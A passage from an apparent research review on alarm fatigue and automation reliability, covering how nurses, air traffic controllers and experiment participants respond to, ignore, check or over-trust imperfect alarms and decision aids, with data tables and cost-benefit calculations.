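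In recent studies, the problem appears larger in staff surveys than in direct observation. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), a review, cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira (2026), in *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, combined a questionnaire with observation at a hospital in São Paulo. In the questionnaire, 85% of nurses and 70% of nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. During 84 hours of observation, however, staff left only three of 49 alarms unanswered for five minutes or more, and the average response took 2.5 minutes.

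The contrast between the questionnaire answers and the observations is smaller than it looks. The observers watched one device at a time and left out alarms caused by washing or moving the patient. The units also routinely silenced respiratory-rate alarms, and staff adjusted the alarm limits for each patient every day. The observed alarms were therefore fewer and probably more informative than those staff had in mind when they answered the questionnaire. Staff eventually acted on all three neglected alarms, for example by changing a drug infusion or calling a physiotherapist.

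Ron and colleagues found much lower response rates in two Israeli intensive care units. Before any intervention, staff visibly responded to 65% of alarms in the children's unit and 50% in the adult unit, even though the researchers left out alarms that observers judged irrelevant and counted a glance at the monitor as a response.

### Air traffic controllers

In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for this effect among working air traffic controllers, who receive an alert when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The researchers analysed flight tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres. If false alerts teach controllers to ignore alerts, the centres with a higher share of false ones should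 have had slower responses and more neglected conflicts.

Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts or that responses were slower. Often the controllers had seen the conflict coming and changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

The air traffic alerts were more reliable than the worst laboratory alarms, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the laboratory work. With 28% to 58% of alerts false, their PPV was between 0.42 and 0.72, and participants in the experiment by Getty and colleagues still responded quickly at 0.39. We therefore cannot tell from the air traffic study how controllers would treat alerts that were right one time in ten.

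Controllers also follow the same aircraft on radar, so they can judge an alert against what they see, much as the participants of Manzey and colleagues could check an alarm against the raw data. The student pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe could see the traffic too, and the alarm-prone alert improved both their accuracy and their performance on the other task. Nurses in the 2015 hospital study had less information when they were outside a patient's room. The text message sent to their phones gave the room number and the word "monitor" but nothing about the patient or the type of alarm, so they had to walk to the room to check.

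Some unanswered alarms are early or redundant. A conflict alert may be correct about two converging aircraft but give the controller no new information, because he or she has already planned a turn. Hospital alarms can also be redundant. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017) describes a neonatal unit where nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms, and their own care of the infant had probably set off many of these. Researchers who count inaction after such alarms as non-response will overstate the cry-wolf effect. These alarms may also damage an operator's confidence less than false ones do, since the operator can see that the system was right.

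Training and accountability probably matter as well. Controllers and nurses learn which patterns are dangerous, and they answer for a collision or a death, whereas a student in an experiment loses a small bonus. Controllers and nurses also work in teams, and one person's failure to respond is less dangerous if a colleague also hears the alarm. McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023), in *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, staged critical low-oxygen alarms on children's wards and identified several things that helped staff respond, including secondary notification and team-based care. The experiments on cross-checking give good evidence that an independent view reduces the effect. The evidence for the other explanations is more circumstantial, because nobody has varied training or accountability in these workplaces while holding the alarms constant.

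### When ignoring an alarm is an error

Ignoring alarms can produce the highest share of correct decisions and still be unsafe, because accuracy counts an unnecessary walk to a patient and an untreated emergency as equal errors. A nurse who ignored all 11,745 alarms in the 2017 study would have been right 99.6% of the time but would have missed all 50 that needed action.

Even a proper weighing of the harms does not justify answering every alarm at once. There were 234 useless alarms for each actionable one, so answering them all is worthwhile only if neglecting an actionable alarm does more than 234 times as much harm as a needless visit. That is easily true for an impending cardiac arrest, but the harm from each needless visit grows as visits accumulate. At two minutes each, 11,695 needless visits would take 390 hours, compared with 551 hours of filming. The real figure would be lower because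 nurses were already in the room for some of the alarms, but most nurses also had other patients to care for.

Nurses therefore have to be selective, but the way they select can be dangerous. Getty and colleagues judged which strategies were optimal by the payoffs to the participants themselves. At work, the operator bears the burden of each interruption, while a patient or passenger suffers most of the harm from a neglected event. An operator who responds sensibly to the burden of interruptions may give too little weight to that harm.

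Silencing an alarm is riskier than ignoring it once, because silencing turns later true alarms into misses. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), an interview study of intensive care nurses, one nurse said of an alarm that had sounded continuously for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another recalled a patient whose blood pressure suddenly fell while a colleague had her back turned and the blood pressure alarm was off. Staff resuscitated the patient, who did not recover as well as they had hoped.

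### Restoring the response

The learning account implies that hospitals should raise the PPV of alarms, and that staff will respond more as they notice the improvement. Ron and colleagues tried to raise it by training nurses to set the limits on bedside monitors, a decision previously left to physicians, so that the limits would suit each patient. Afterwards, most nurses who gave feedback felt more confident about setting limits. The response rate rose from 65% to 69% in the children's unit and stayed at 50% in the adult unit.

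The study is a weak test of the idea because the researchers did not set out to measure whether the new limits reduced useless alarms. If PPV hardly changed, staff had no reason to respond differently. The follow-up also came only two months after the intervention, and staff who had experienced years of poor alarms might need longer to revise their expectations.

Hospitals can also try to change how staff respond to alarms. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), intensive care nurses who were reminded of good alarm practice responded about 15% to 23% faster, while a comparison group did not improve. So some of the usual delay can be reduced without a better detector. But when most alarms need no action, responding faster to all of them also interrupts other patients' care more often.

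## How operators decide to answer, ignore or check an alarm

An operator who hears an alarm can act on it, ignore it, or check whether it is correct before deciding. Checking requires other evidence about that alarm, such as a camera image or a raw sensor reading. Researchers call this evidence alarm validity information, and they call looking at it cross-checking. Operators without this evidence can only choose how many alarms to answer.

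Operators tend to respond to alarms in one of two ways. In extreme responding, they answer nearly all alarms or nearly none. In probability matching, they answer alarms at about the rate at which the alarms are true.

### Why matching loses

Matching sounds reasonable, but it produces more errors than extreme responding when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. If an operator answers a share r of alarms at random, the share of correct decisions is:

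r × PPV + (1 − r) × (1 − PPV)

At a PPV of 0.7, an operator who matches their response rate to the PPV correctly answers 49% of all alarms (0.7 × 0.7) and correctly ignores 9% (0.3 × 0.3), for a total of 58% correct. An operator who answers every alarm is right 70% of the time, because each alarm is more likely to be true than false. By the same reasoning, ignoring every alarm is the better choice when PPV is below 0.5.

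Matching reduces accuracy the most at PPVs of 0.25 and 0.75, where it gives 62.5% correct decisions instead of 75%. At a PPV of 0.5 it doesn't reduce accuracy, because every strategy is right half the time.

Matching is still a poor compromise when misses are worse than false alarms. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true, and an operator loses 3 points for ignoring a true alarm and 1 point for answering a false one. Answering everything loses 70 points and ignoring everything loses 90. An operator who answers 30 alarms at random will on average answer 21 false ones and ignore 21 true ones, losing 84 points. The unequal penalties change which extreme is better, but one extreme still beats any random mixture of the two.

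### Group averages that hide individual strategies

The main early evidence for matching comes from the experiment in Bliss's dissertation, which Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) published as *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, and the other 10% answered all the alarms or none. According to Schuler, this minority ignored the alarms when 25% were true and answered them when 75% were true, which is the best strategy if both errors are equally harmful.

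The alarms in this experiment also differed in urgency, shown by green, yellow and red lights with corresponding cockpit sounds. A student who answered the red alarms and skipped the green ones would have had an intermediate response rate without choosing at random. But urgency had only a modest effect, so this can't explain most of the matching.

Manzey and colleagues removed such differences in the first of their four experiments. In their simulated chemical plant, 56 students did arithmetic to order chemicals while a red or green light marked each container of finished product, about six a minute. They had five seconds to send a container for rework or let it pass, and could not check it. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one. After the students had practised on 100 containers with feedback, the researchers told them exactly how many true and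 false alarms to expect.

On average, response rates rose with PPV much as matching would predict. The individual results, from the second block of 100 containers, were quite different. In the table, people who ignored at least 90% of alarms or answered at least 90% are classed as extreme, and the rest as mixed. The last two columns compare the accuracy expected from the mixed group's response rate with the best possible accuracy.

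| PPV | Ignored nearly all | Mixed | Answered nearly all | Mixed group's response rate | Expected accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% | 64% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – | – | 90% |

At a PPV of 0.3, five people ignored nearly all alarms, five answered about 47% of them and one answered nearly all. If the first five answered none, the group's average response rate was about 30%, equal to the PPV, even though the typical member did not respond at that rate. Across the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, 16 of 35 people ignored more than 90% of alarms.

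Responding was far more extreme here than Bliss and colleagues reported. The students in the chemical plant knew the exact odds, which may have made the best strategy easier to see. The definition of extreme responding may also matter, because someone who answers 92% of alarms counts as extreme under a 90% rule but not under an all-or-none rule. At a PPV of 0.1, the 90% rule can't separate extreme responding from probability matching, since a perfect matcher would ignore 90% of alarms.

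Manzey and colleagues conclude that if operators can't check alarms and most alarms are true, designers might as well automate the response. If most alarms are false but a miss would be disastrous, they recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, as airlines require pilots to do with collision-avoidance alerts.

### When checking is worth the effort

Checking gives the operator a way to avoid both errors, but it takes time from other work. Let C be the cost of a check that always reveals the truth, with M and F again the losses from an unhandled event and a needless response. Checking is cheaper than both ignoring the alarm (PPV × M) and answering it ((1 − PPV) × F) when:

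C/M < PPV < 1 − C/F

If an operator loses 4 points for ignoring a true alarm (M), 4 for answering a false one (F) and 1 for checking, the operator should ignore alarms with a positive predictive value (PPV) below 0.25, answer those above 0.75 and check the ones in between. A larger penalty for checking narrows this middle range, which disappears when the penalty reaches 2 points. Schuler gives an equivalent rule, with values taken from the task's scoring.

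When both errors are equally harmful, the range is symmetrical around 0.5. An alarm that is 90% likely to be false should then get as much checking as one that is 90% likely to be true, because in either case the operator can decide correctly nine times in ten without checking.

### Checking alarms that are almost certainly false

In their second experiment, with 80 new students, Manzey and colleagues added a button that opened an image of the container's heat distribution. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not order chemicals, and was always accurate. In the third experiment, students had to check both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. The fourth used the shorter check again but added a third task, opening and closing valves in a set order to replace coolant. The table gives the most common response to alarms in each experiment.

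| Experiment | Students | PPV 0.1 | PPV 0.3 and 0.5 | PPV 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-second check | 80 | Check | Check | Check |
| 14-second check | 60 | Check | Check | Check |
| 8-second check, extra task | 60 | Ignore | Check | Answer |

With the eight-second check, no student ignored 90% of alarms, even in the group where 90% were false. Only two students in the two lowest-PPV groups ignored more than half. At a PPV of 0.9, students answered most alarms without checking. They accepted a 10% chance of a needless response but not a 10% chance of a miss, although both errors lost them the same number of points.

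Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking. Because of it, the groups with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions about them. At a PPV of 0.1, 98% of decisions were correct, compared with 82% at 0.7. But students with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed about 61 chemical orders per block, while their counterparts in the first experiment, who couldn't check alarms, completed about 75.

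The points in the experiment give a rough idea of whether checking was worthwhile. Each order earned 1.5 points, so the 14 lost orders amounted to about 21 points. At a PPV of 0.1, there were about 42 alarms per block. Ignoring all of them would have given 90% correct decisions, so the rise to 98% was worth about 13 points. At a PPV of 0.3, ignoring all 47 alarms would have given 70% correct decisions, so the rise to 95% was worth about 47 points. By this calculation, only the checking at a PPV of 0.1 looks excessive, and even that would have been worthwhile if a miss had lost about 1.6 times as many points as a false alarm. The calculation compares different groups of students and uses an average for the lost orders, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between the two PPVs.

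Making the check longer had surprisingly little effect. Students checked slightly less at every PPV, but only three of 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. They completed about 59 orders, the same as students in the first block of the previous experiment. The longer checks therefore do not seem to have reduced their other work much, which may be why they kept checking.

The extra task had a larger effect. With it, students ignored most alarms at a PPV of 0.1, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. They still checked more at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7, although the risk of a wrong decision without checking was the same at both.

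Workload also affected how often students checked green lights. In the second experiment, lowering the share of green lights that were correct (the NPV) from 0.98 to 0.93 raised the share that students checked from zero to about 40%. With the extra task, the same change raised it only to about 9%.

Checks at work are rarely as conclusive as those in the experiment. A nurse's look at a patient or a controller's look at a radar screen may leave some doubt, which makes checking less useful. Responding in the experiment took only a click or two. If responding had meant evacuating a building, students might have checked more of the alarms with high PPVs.

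### Fear of missing an event, or reluctance to contradict the alarm

People might check improbable alarms because they fear missing an event or because they dislike overruling the system. Either motive would lead them to check when an alarm sounds. But when the system reports that all is well, someone who fears a miss should check carefully, while someone who dislikes overruling the system should accept the report.

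Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tried to remove the fear by giving people a low-risk monitoring task and calling the alarm system an "assistant system". The group whose cues were 10% correct still put a great deal of effort into checking, while the group whose cues were 90% correct did not. This pattern was almost identical to the earlier one. Günzler and Manzey attribute the pattern to a commission bias, a general tendency to find it more acceptable to err by following a cue than by contradicting it.

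Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016) gives more support to fear of a miss. The researchers showed 72 students a blurred grid of nine digits for one second, with a cue suggesting whether it contained a 3. Students could decide at once or give up two points to see the grid for three more seconds. A correct decision earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look raised the expected score if it cut the chance of error by more than 10 percentage points.

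Half the students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system that gave red and green cues. The others believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid that gave dark and light blue ones. The points were the same. Each group used one of three systems:

| System | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alarm-prone | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Miss-prone | 0.8 | 0.6 |

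Students rechecked more when they thought they were screening for cancer than when they thought they were sorting tissue, but almost all of the increase came from those with the alarm-prone system. These students rechecked the most of any group under the cancer description and the least under the tissue description. Under the cancer description, they also often rechecked "no target" cues, although their system's negative predictive value was no lower than the neutral system's.

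With the neutral system, students rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even though both were right 80% of the time. Fear of missing a target can explain this, but reluctance to contradict the system can't. Wiczorek and Meyer favour fear of a miss as the explanation, though they note that students who thought they were sorting tissue did the same, even though overlooking one type of tissue should have seemed no worse than overlooking the other.

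The task itself may be partly responsible. Someone who spots a 3 in a blurred grid can be fairly sure it is there, but someone who doesn't may have overlooked it. Students may therefore have felt less certain about "no target" cues for reasons unrelated to fear or the system. The two experiments are compatible if both motives exist, and neither fully isolates one of them.

### How strategies change with practice

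Measuring a person's strategy over a whole session can be misleading if the strategy changes partway through. Someone who ignores every alarm in the first half and answers every alarm in the second will appear to have used a mixed strategy throughout. *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, by Schuler and Yang, therefore divides a session of 100 trials into quarters.

The 41 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target, while an aid reported whether four photographs contained a threat. Viewing the photographs gave the true answer but hid the tracking task. The aid's PPV was 0.70, which participants had to learn from feedback. By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 either followed at least 90% of alarms without checking or followed no more than 10% that way, and the two groups were almost equal in size. The low group could include people who checked every alarm as well as people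 who ignored alarms. Because of this split, the rise in the average rate of following alarms unchecked, from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last, does not show that individuals moved gradually towards matching.

Schuler's later experiment separated ignoring alarms from checking them. In it, 125 students did much the same tasks, 25 at each of five PPVs. The table shows how many used each extreme strategy for alarms in the first and last quarters.

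| PPV | Answered nearly all | Checked nearly all | Ignored nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0 → 0 | 11 → 10 | 0 → 6 |
| 0.33 | 3 → 1 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 3 |
| 0.46 | 1 → 4 | 18 → 13 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.57 | 3 → 8 | 10 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.67 | 2 → 7 | 9 → 7 | 0 → 0 |

At first, no student ignored nearly all the alarms, but some of those whose alarms were most often false began to do so as they learned how often the aid was wrong. At a PPV of 0.18, the average share of alarms ignored without checking rose from 8% to 36%. At 0.57 and 0.67, more students learned to answer without checking. The cry-wolf effect thus returned even though every student could check the alarms, and without the third task that Manzey and colleagues had needed to bring it back.

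The likely reason is that checking lowered students' tracking scores. Schuler found that they scored 3.97 fewer points on trials in which they checked, while a correct decision about a threat was worth at most 5. With M and F both at 5, checking is worthwhile only if it loses fewer than 2.5 points. By this estimate, the students should never have checked, and should have answered all alarms at PPVs above 0.5 and none below. The true loss may have been smaller, because students who were worse at tracking may also have checked more often, which would inflate the estimate.

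Practice moved many people towards the best strategy, but slowly. The number of students who checked nearly every alarm fell from 59 to 45, so more than a third still did so at the end. Each quarter had few alarms (about 11 when the PPV was 0.18), so one or two decisions could move a person into or out of an extreme category.

### Why people match

Psychologists have studied matching for decades in guessing games where people repeatedly choose between two options that pay off at different rates. One explanation is that matching is a mental shortcut. In the experiments in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016), people with money at stake kept matching even when there was no pattern to exploit. Many agreed that always choosing the likelier option was better once the researchers described that strategy. Matchers also scored lower on the cognitive reflection test, which measures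 how readily people question an intuitive answer.

Another explanation is that people are looking for patterns. A person who believes the outcomes follow a hidden sequence will keep switching between options to predict it, and so choose each one about as often as it is rewarded. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* by having adults choose between shapes over 240 trials, with one shape rewarded 70% of the time. With two shapes, people matched or chose the better shape somewhat more often than matching predicts. With three, where a pattern would be harder to find, they came closer to choosing the best shape every time. Baboons favoured the best shape in both versions, which suggests that doing so takes less thought than matching.

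Saldana and colleagues also cite evidence that people still match when researchers show them totals instead of a sequence and ask for a set of predictions at once. This is a problem for this explanation because people then have little opportunity to look for patterns. Saldana and colleagues accept that matching may have several causes.

Searching for patterns is a weak explanation for what students did in the chemical plant, because the alarms came in random order and the students knew the totals in advance. A shortcut is more plausible, and it fits the shift towards extreme strategies that Schuler and Yang saw with practice.

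Neither explanation accounts for the mixed group answering more alarms than matching predicts. In guessing games, people who depart from matching usually choose the likelier option too often. At a PPV of 0.3, most alarms were false, so the same tendency would have led the group to answer fewer than 30% of them, but it answered 47%. At a PPV of 0.5, neither option was likelier and ignoring alarms left more time for other work, yet the group answered 66%.

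Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms and answered some of them as a compromise. This fits the checking experiments, in which people went to considerable trouble to avoid dismissing an alarm that was probably false. The direct evidence is limited, because the mixed group had only five people at 0.3 and seven at 0.5, and the result at 0.3 was not statistically significant.

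Explaining the best strategy to operators would help separate the two causes. If they answer some alarms as a shortcut, many should stop once they see the arithmetic, but if they are reluctant to dismiss a possible emergency, they may accept the arithmetic and keep answering some alarms.

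## How misses change attention while the system is silent

When a system misses an event, no alarm prompts the operator to check. An operator who wants to catch misses therefore has to keep looking at the underlying data, which takes attention away from other work. Operators who know that a system misses events tend to do this. Those who have rarely or never noticed a miss tend to look at the data less, and are then likely to overlook the next miss.

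### Where pilots looked

In their drone-control experiment, Wickens and colleagues recorded what pilots looked at while waiting for an alarm. The table gives the percentage of time pilots spent looking at each display when they were not inspecting a target.

| Display | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground image (target search) | 50.0 | 58.7 | 56.4 | 45.5 |
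| Navigation map | 36.7 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| System gauges | 13.0 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 18.6 |
| Message box | 4.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 11.9 |

Pilots with a perfect alarm looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots with no alarm. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alarm and spent less time on the ground image. The columns add up to more than 100%, so the differences between groups are more informative than the exact shares.

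The evidence for the extra gauge-watching is fairly weak. The paper reports that the miss-prone group differed significantly from both the no-alarm and the alarm-prone groups, but the p-values match one-sided tests. With two-sided tests, both p-values would be above the usual 0.05 limit.

Pilots protected their most important task, flying to assigned targets and reporting on them. Their tracking and reports changed little with the alarm's reliability. But in the secondary search for camouflaged targets on the ground, pilots with the miss-prone alarm found fewer targets than pilots with no alarm and took longer to respond to them, about 10 seconds instead of 6, although neither difference was clearly significant.

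The extra watching did not help pilots catch more faults. When they were busy, those with the miss-prone alarm detected far fewer than those with no alarm. The researchers measured the extra looks during quiet periods, when every group detected every fault anyway, which likely explains the lack of benefit. During demanding periods, pilots may have had no attention to spare for the gauges.

### How attention shifts with experience

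Pilots in that experiment knew from the start which kind of error to expect. In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) examined how people adjust when they have to discover the miss rate themselves. The 65 students in their study tracked a moving cursor with a joystick, managed fuel levels and watched four engine gauges, on which 16 faults occurred in each of three ten-minute blocks. One group had no alarm, and the other four had alarms that missed 5, 4, 2 or 1 of the 16 faults and never gave a false alarm. The researchers told the students with alarms only that the alarm was imperfect.

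Students whose alarm missed five faults per block looked at the gauges more and more as the session went on, much as the group with no alarm did. The increase happened only while the alarm was silent, as Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance predicts. The students took most of the extra time from the tracking task, and their tracking error rose from 118 to 127 while every other group's fell.

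However, this group had the lowest tracking error at the start, and by the last block the five groups were about equal. The experiment therefore shows that this group's tracking got worse, but not that a miss-prone alarm left people worse off than no alarm. The alarm still helped with the gauges, since the students and the alarm together detected 91% of faults, while students working alone detected 73%.

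### How few misses it takes

Small changes in the miss rate can have large effects on reliance. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), cited by Schuler, participants ran a simulated chemical plant for two blocks of 800 seconds. A fall in NPV from 0.98 to 0.93 reduced unchecked reliance as much as a fall in PPV from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced unchecked compliance.

Five more misses per 100 silences had the same effect as 20 more false alarms per 100 alarms. The risk of error rose 3.5-fold during silence (from 2% to 7%) and threefold after an alarm (from 10% to 30%), so the relative increases were much closer than the absolute ones. People may have responded to the relative increase, in which case they were about equally sensitive to both kinds of error.

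The value of checking offers another explanation. If a check costs C and always reveals the truth, and an unhandled event costs M, checking during silence is worthwhile when:

(1 − NPV) × M > C

In the similar experiment by Manzey and colleagues, M was 4, the difference between earning two points and losing two. A check was worth 0.08 points at an NPV of 0.98 and 0.28 points at 0.93. The students' lost chemical orders suggest that they lost roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points per check. Checking therefore clearly lost points overall at the higher NPV but nearly broke even at the lower one, so the rise in checks of green lights from zero to about 40% is roughly what we would expect from people who weigh gains against losses. Checks rose much less when the researchers added a third task, which also makes sense because each check then took time from more work.

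False alarms can also lead operators to check during silence. According to *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), reliance also depended on PPV, while compliance did not depend on NPV. Wiczorek and Meyer likewise found that people with a miss-prone system rechecked often only after an all-clear, whereas people with an alarm-prone system in the high-risk condition rechecked more after both alarms and all-clears.

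### Whether people fear misses more than false alarms

Some researchers think people react strongly to misses because they would rather cause a false alarm than a miss. Manzey and colleagues suggested this as one explanation for over-checking. Students in the experiment lost the same number of points for either error, but they may have been thinking of a real chemical plant, where a missed fault could be far worse than a needless intervention.

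Schuler's meta-analysis gives this idea some support. As predictive values fell, people's checking rose more steeply during silence than after alarms, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08) and few articles had measured checking.

However, other results from Manzey and colleagues are hard to explain by fear of misses alone. Ignoring an alarm with a PPV of 0.3 carries a 30% risk of a miss, and trusting a green light with an NPV of 0.72 carries a 28% risk. Someone who mainly feared misses should check about equally often in both cases. In the experiment with the third task, students' most common response to those alarms was to check, but they checked only about 30% of those green lights.

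The first experiment, in which students could not check, is even stronger evidence against the idea. In one group, only 41% of green lights were correct, so a container with a green light was more likely to be faulty than sound. With equal penalties, the best strategy was to send every container for rework. Fear of a miss should have made that choice easier, yet only two of the ten students sent at least 90% of the containers with green lights for rework.

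These results fit better with the commission bias that Günzler and Manzey propose, which would make people reluctant to contradict an all-clear as well as an alarm. Attention may matter too, because an alarm has already interrupted the operator, and checking then is less disruptive than breaking off other work during silence. Fear of a miss probably still contributes, since students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment rechecked more when they believed they were screening for cancer.

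### Complacency and omission errors

Operators who trust a system's silence too readily are often called complacent. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that definitions of complacency vary, but generally involve an operator who monitors an automated system less often than they should and performs worse as a result. One result is an omission error, in which a person fails to act on an event because the automation did not report it.

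To show that automation causes such errors, researchers have to show that people would have noticed the same events without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that did this. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching for gauge readings and map positions that called for a button press. Half had an aid that told them when to respond. The aid stayed silent for six of the 100 events. The students knew that it could miss some events and that the gauges and map were always right.

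Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six events on average, and students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. That is a miss rate of about 41% compared with 3%. (Skitka's text gives the aided group's accuracy as 65%, but 2.44 errors out of six works out at 59%.)

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But it helped only with the events it detected and made students worse at noticing the others, so its value depends on which events are dangerous. Students with the aid also paid less attention to the gauges and map, yet did not do measurably better at their other task, tracking the target.

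A second experiment tested several remedies with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Some students were warned about omission errors or told to verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each of its messages. Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six, and none of these measures made a significant difference. Adding a second person did not help either, although that person also had arithmetic problems to solve and so could not watch full-time.

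The warning did reduce how often students followed an incorrect instruction from the aid, from 3.84 to 2.59 times out of six. It helped with these errors but not with omissions, possibly because an incorrect instruction gives people something specific to verify. The "Verify" prompt had the same limitation, because it appeared only when the aid gave a message.

Complacency also depends on what else the operator has to do. Merritt and colleagues describe earlier research in which people overlooked more failures when the automation was highly and consistently reliable, but only if they had several tasks. When monitoring was their only task, reliability made no difference. Other researchers moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem, which suggests that people neglected the display because they prioritised other tasks, not because it was out of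 view.

Checking less often while the system is silent may be sensible. If one silence in every 1,000 hides a missed event, checking every silence is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a check. Merritt and colleagues note that some researchers therefore judge complacency against the best possible rate of monitoring. By this standard, an operator who overlooks a rare miss has not necessarily been careless.

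### Why the rarest misses are the hardest to catch

The results from Onnasch and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often students caught the faults that the alarm missed. The estimates in the last column of the table assume that students dealt with every fault the alarm detected. If they overlooked some of the detected faults, they must have caught more of the faults the alarm missed than the table shows.

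| Faults missed by the alarm, per block of 16 | All faults detected | Share of missed faults that students caught |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (no alarm) | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 91% | 70% |
| 4 | 92% | 70% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% |
| 1 | 96% | 33% |

By this estimate, students with the two least reliable alarms caught the faults their alarm missed almost as often as people with no alarm caught faults. Students with the most reliable alarm caught only a third of the faults it missed, although they and the alarm together still detected the most faults. The estimate for this group is imprecise because each student faced only three misses. But it agrees with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), summarised by Onnasch and colleagues, in which people noticed fewer of the automation's failures as its reliability rose from 87% to 98% and 99.7%. Experience over three sessions of about 100 minutes did not correct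 this.

Overestimating the system's reliability does not explain these errors. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students with the best alarm estimated that it was 87% reliable, and Skitka's students put their aid's reliability at 81%. The true figure was 94% in both cases. People can know that a system misses events, and even overestimate how often, and still not check for them.

Operators can learn from a miss only if they discover it. Suppose an operator checks a share s of silences at random, never learns what happened in the rest and assumes that those were correct. The system will then appear to have an NPV of:

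1 − s × (1 − NPV)

If the true NPV is 0.93 and the operator checks one silence in ten and assumes the rest are correct, the NPV will appear to be 0.993. An operator who never checks will see a perfect record unless the consequences of a miss become visible. Less checking therefore makes the system look better, which can seem to justify checking even less.

The same process can make the difference between a good alarm and a poor one look larger than it is. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, the least reliable alarm missed 15 faults over the session and the most reliable missed 3, a fivefold difference. At the catch rates in the table, students would have discovered about ten or eleven of the 15 misses and one of the 3, a tenfold difference. The researchers gave no feedback about undetected faults, so the students had to learn about misses mainly from the ones they caught.

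Discovering errors appears to change behaviour. Schuler describes an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in which people worked with a decision aid for different lengths of time before it failed. Seeing the aid fail affected them more than seeing it work well. Skitka's correlations are consistent with this. Students who thought the aid had failed more often tended to make fewer omission errors (r of about −0.3), although Skitka's commentary describes the opposite relationship. The correlation doesn't prove that noticing failures made students more careful, because students who watched closely would have both noticed more failures and missed fewer events.

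Operators lose trust in the system mainly after misses they discover, and they respond by taking attention from other tasks to watch the data themselves. An undiscovered miss does not change their trust or attention, even if it does more harm.

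## Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

The main evidence that false alarms do more harm than misses comes from an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, which appeared as a technical report in 2006 and a journal article in 2007. They concluded that false alarms damage performance more because they reduce both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduce only reliance. Later experiments support parts of this conclusion and contradict others.

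### The experiment behind the claim

Thirty-two students did two tasks at once, with instructions to treat them as equally important. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. A bar showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and two boxes gave an ideal value and a permitted deviation, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Students had to work out the safe range, remember it and press a key if the reading left it.

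Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and a fault occurred in 40 of them. One group worked without an aid. The other three heard a synthesised voice whenever their aid detected a fault. One aid was perfect, one gave 32 false alarms and missed no faults, and one missed 32 faults and gave no false alarms, so both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their response had been correct.

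| | No aid | Perfect aid | Alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' fault detection (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time after a true alarm | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any fault or alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

The unaided group heard no alarms, so its response time comes from the matching trials. The technical report gives a tracking error of 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid, yet describes the perfect aid as an improvement. The two figures are probably swapped, so the table reverses them.

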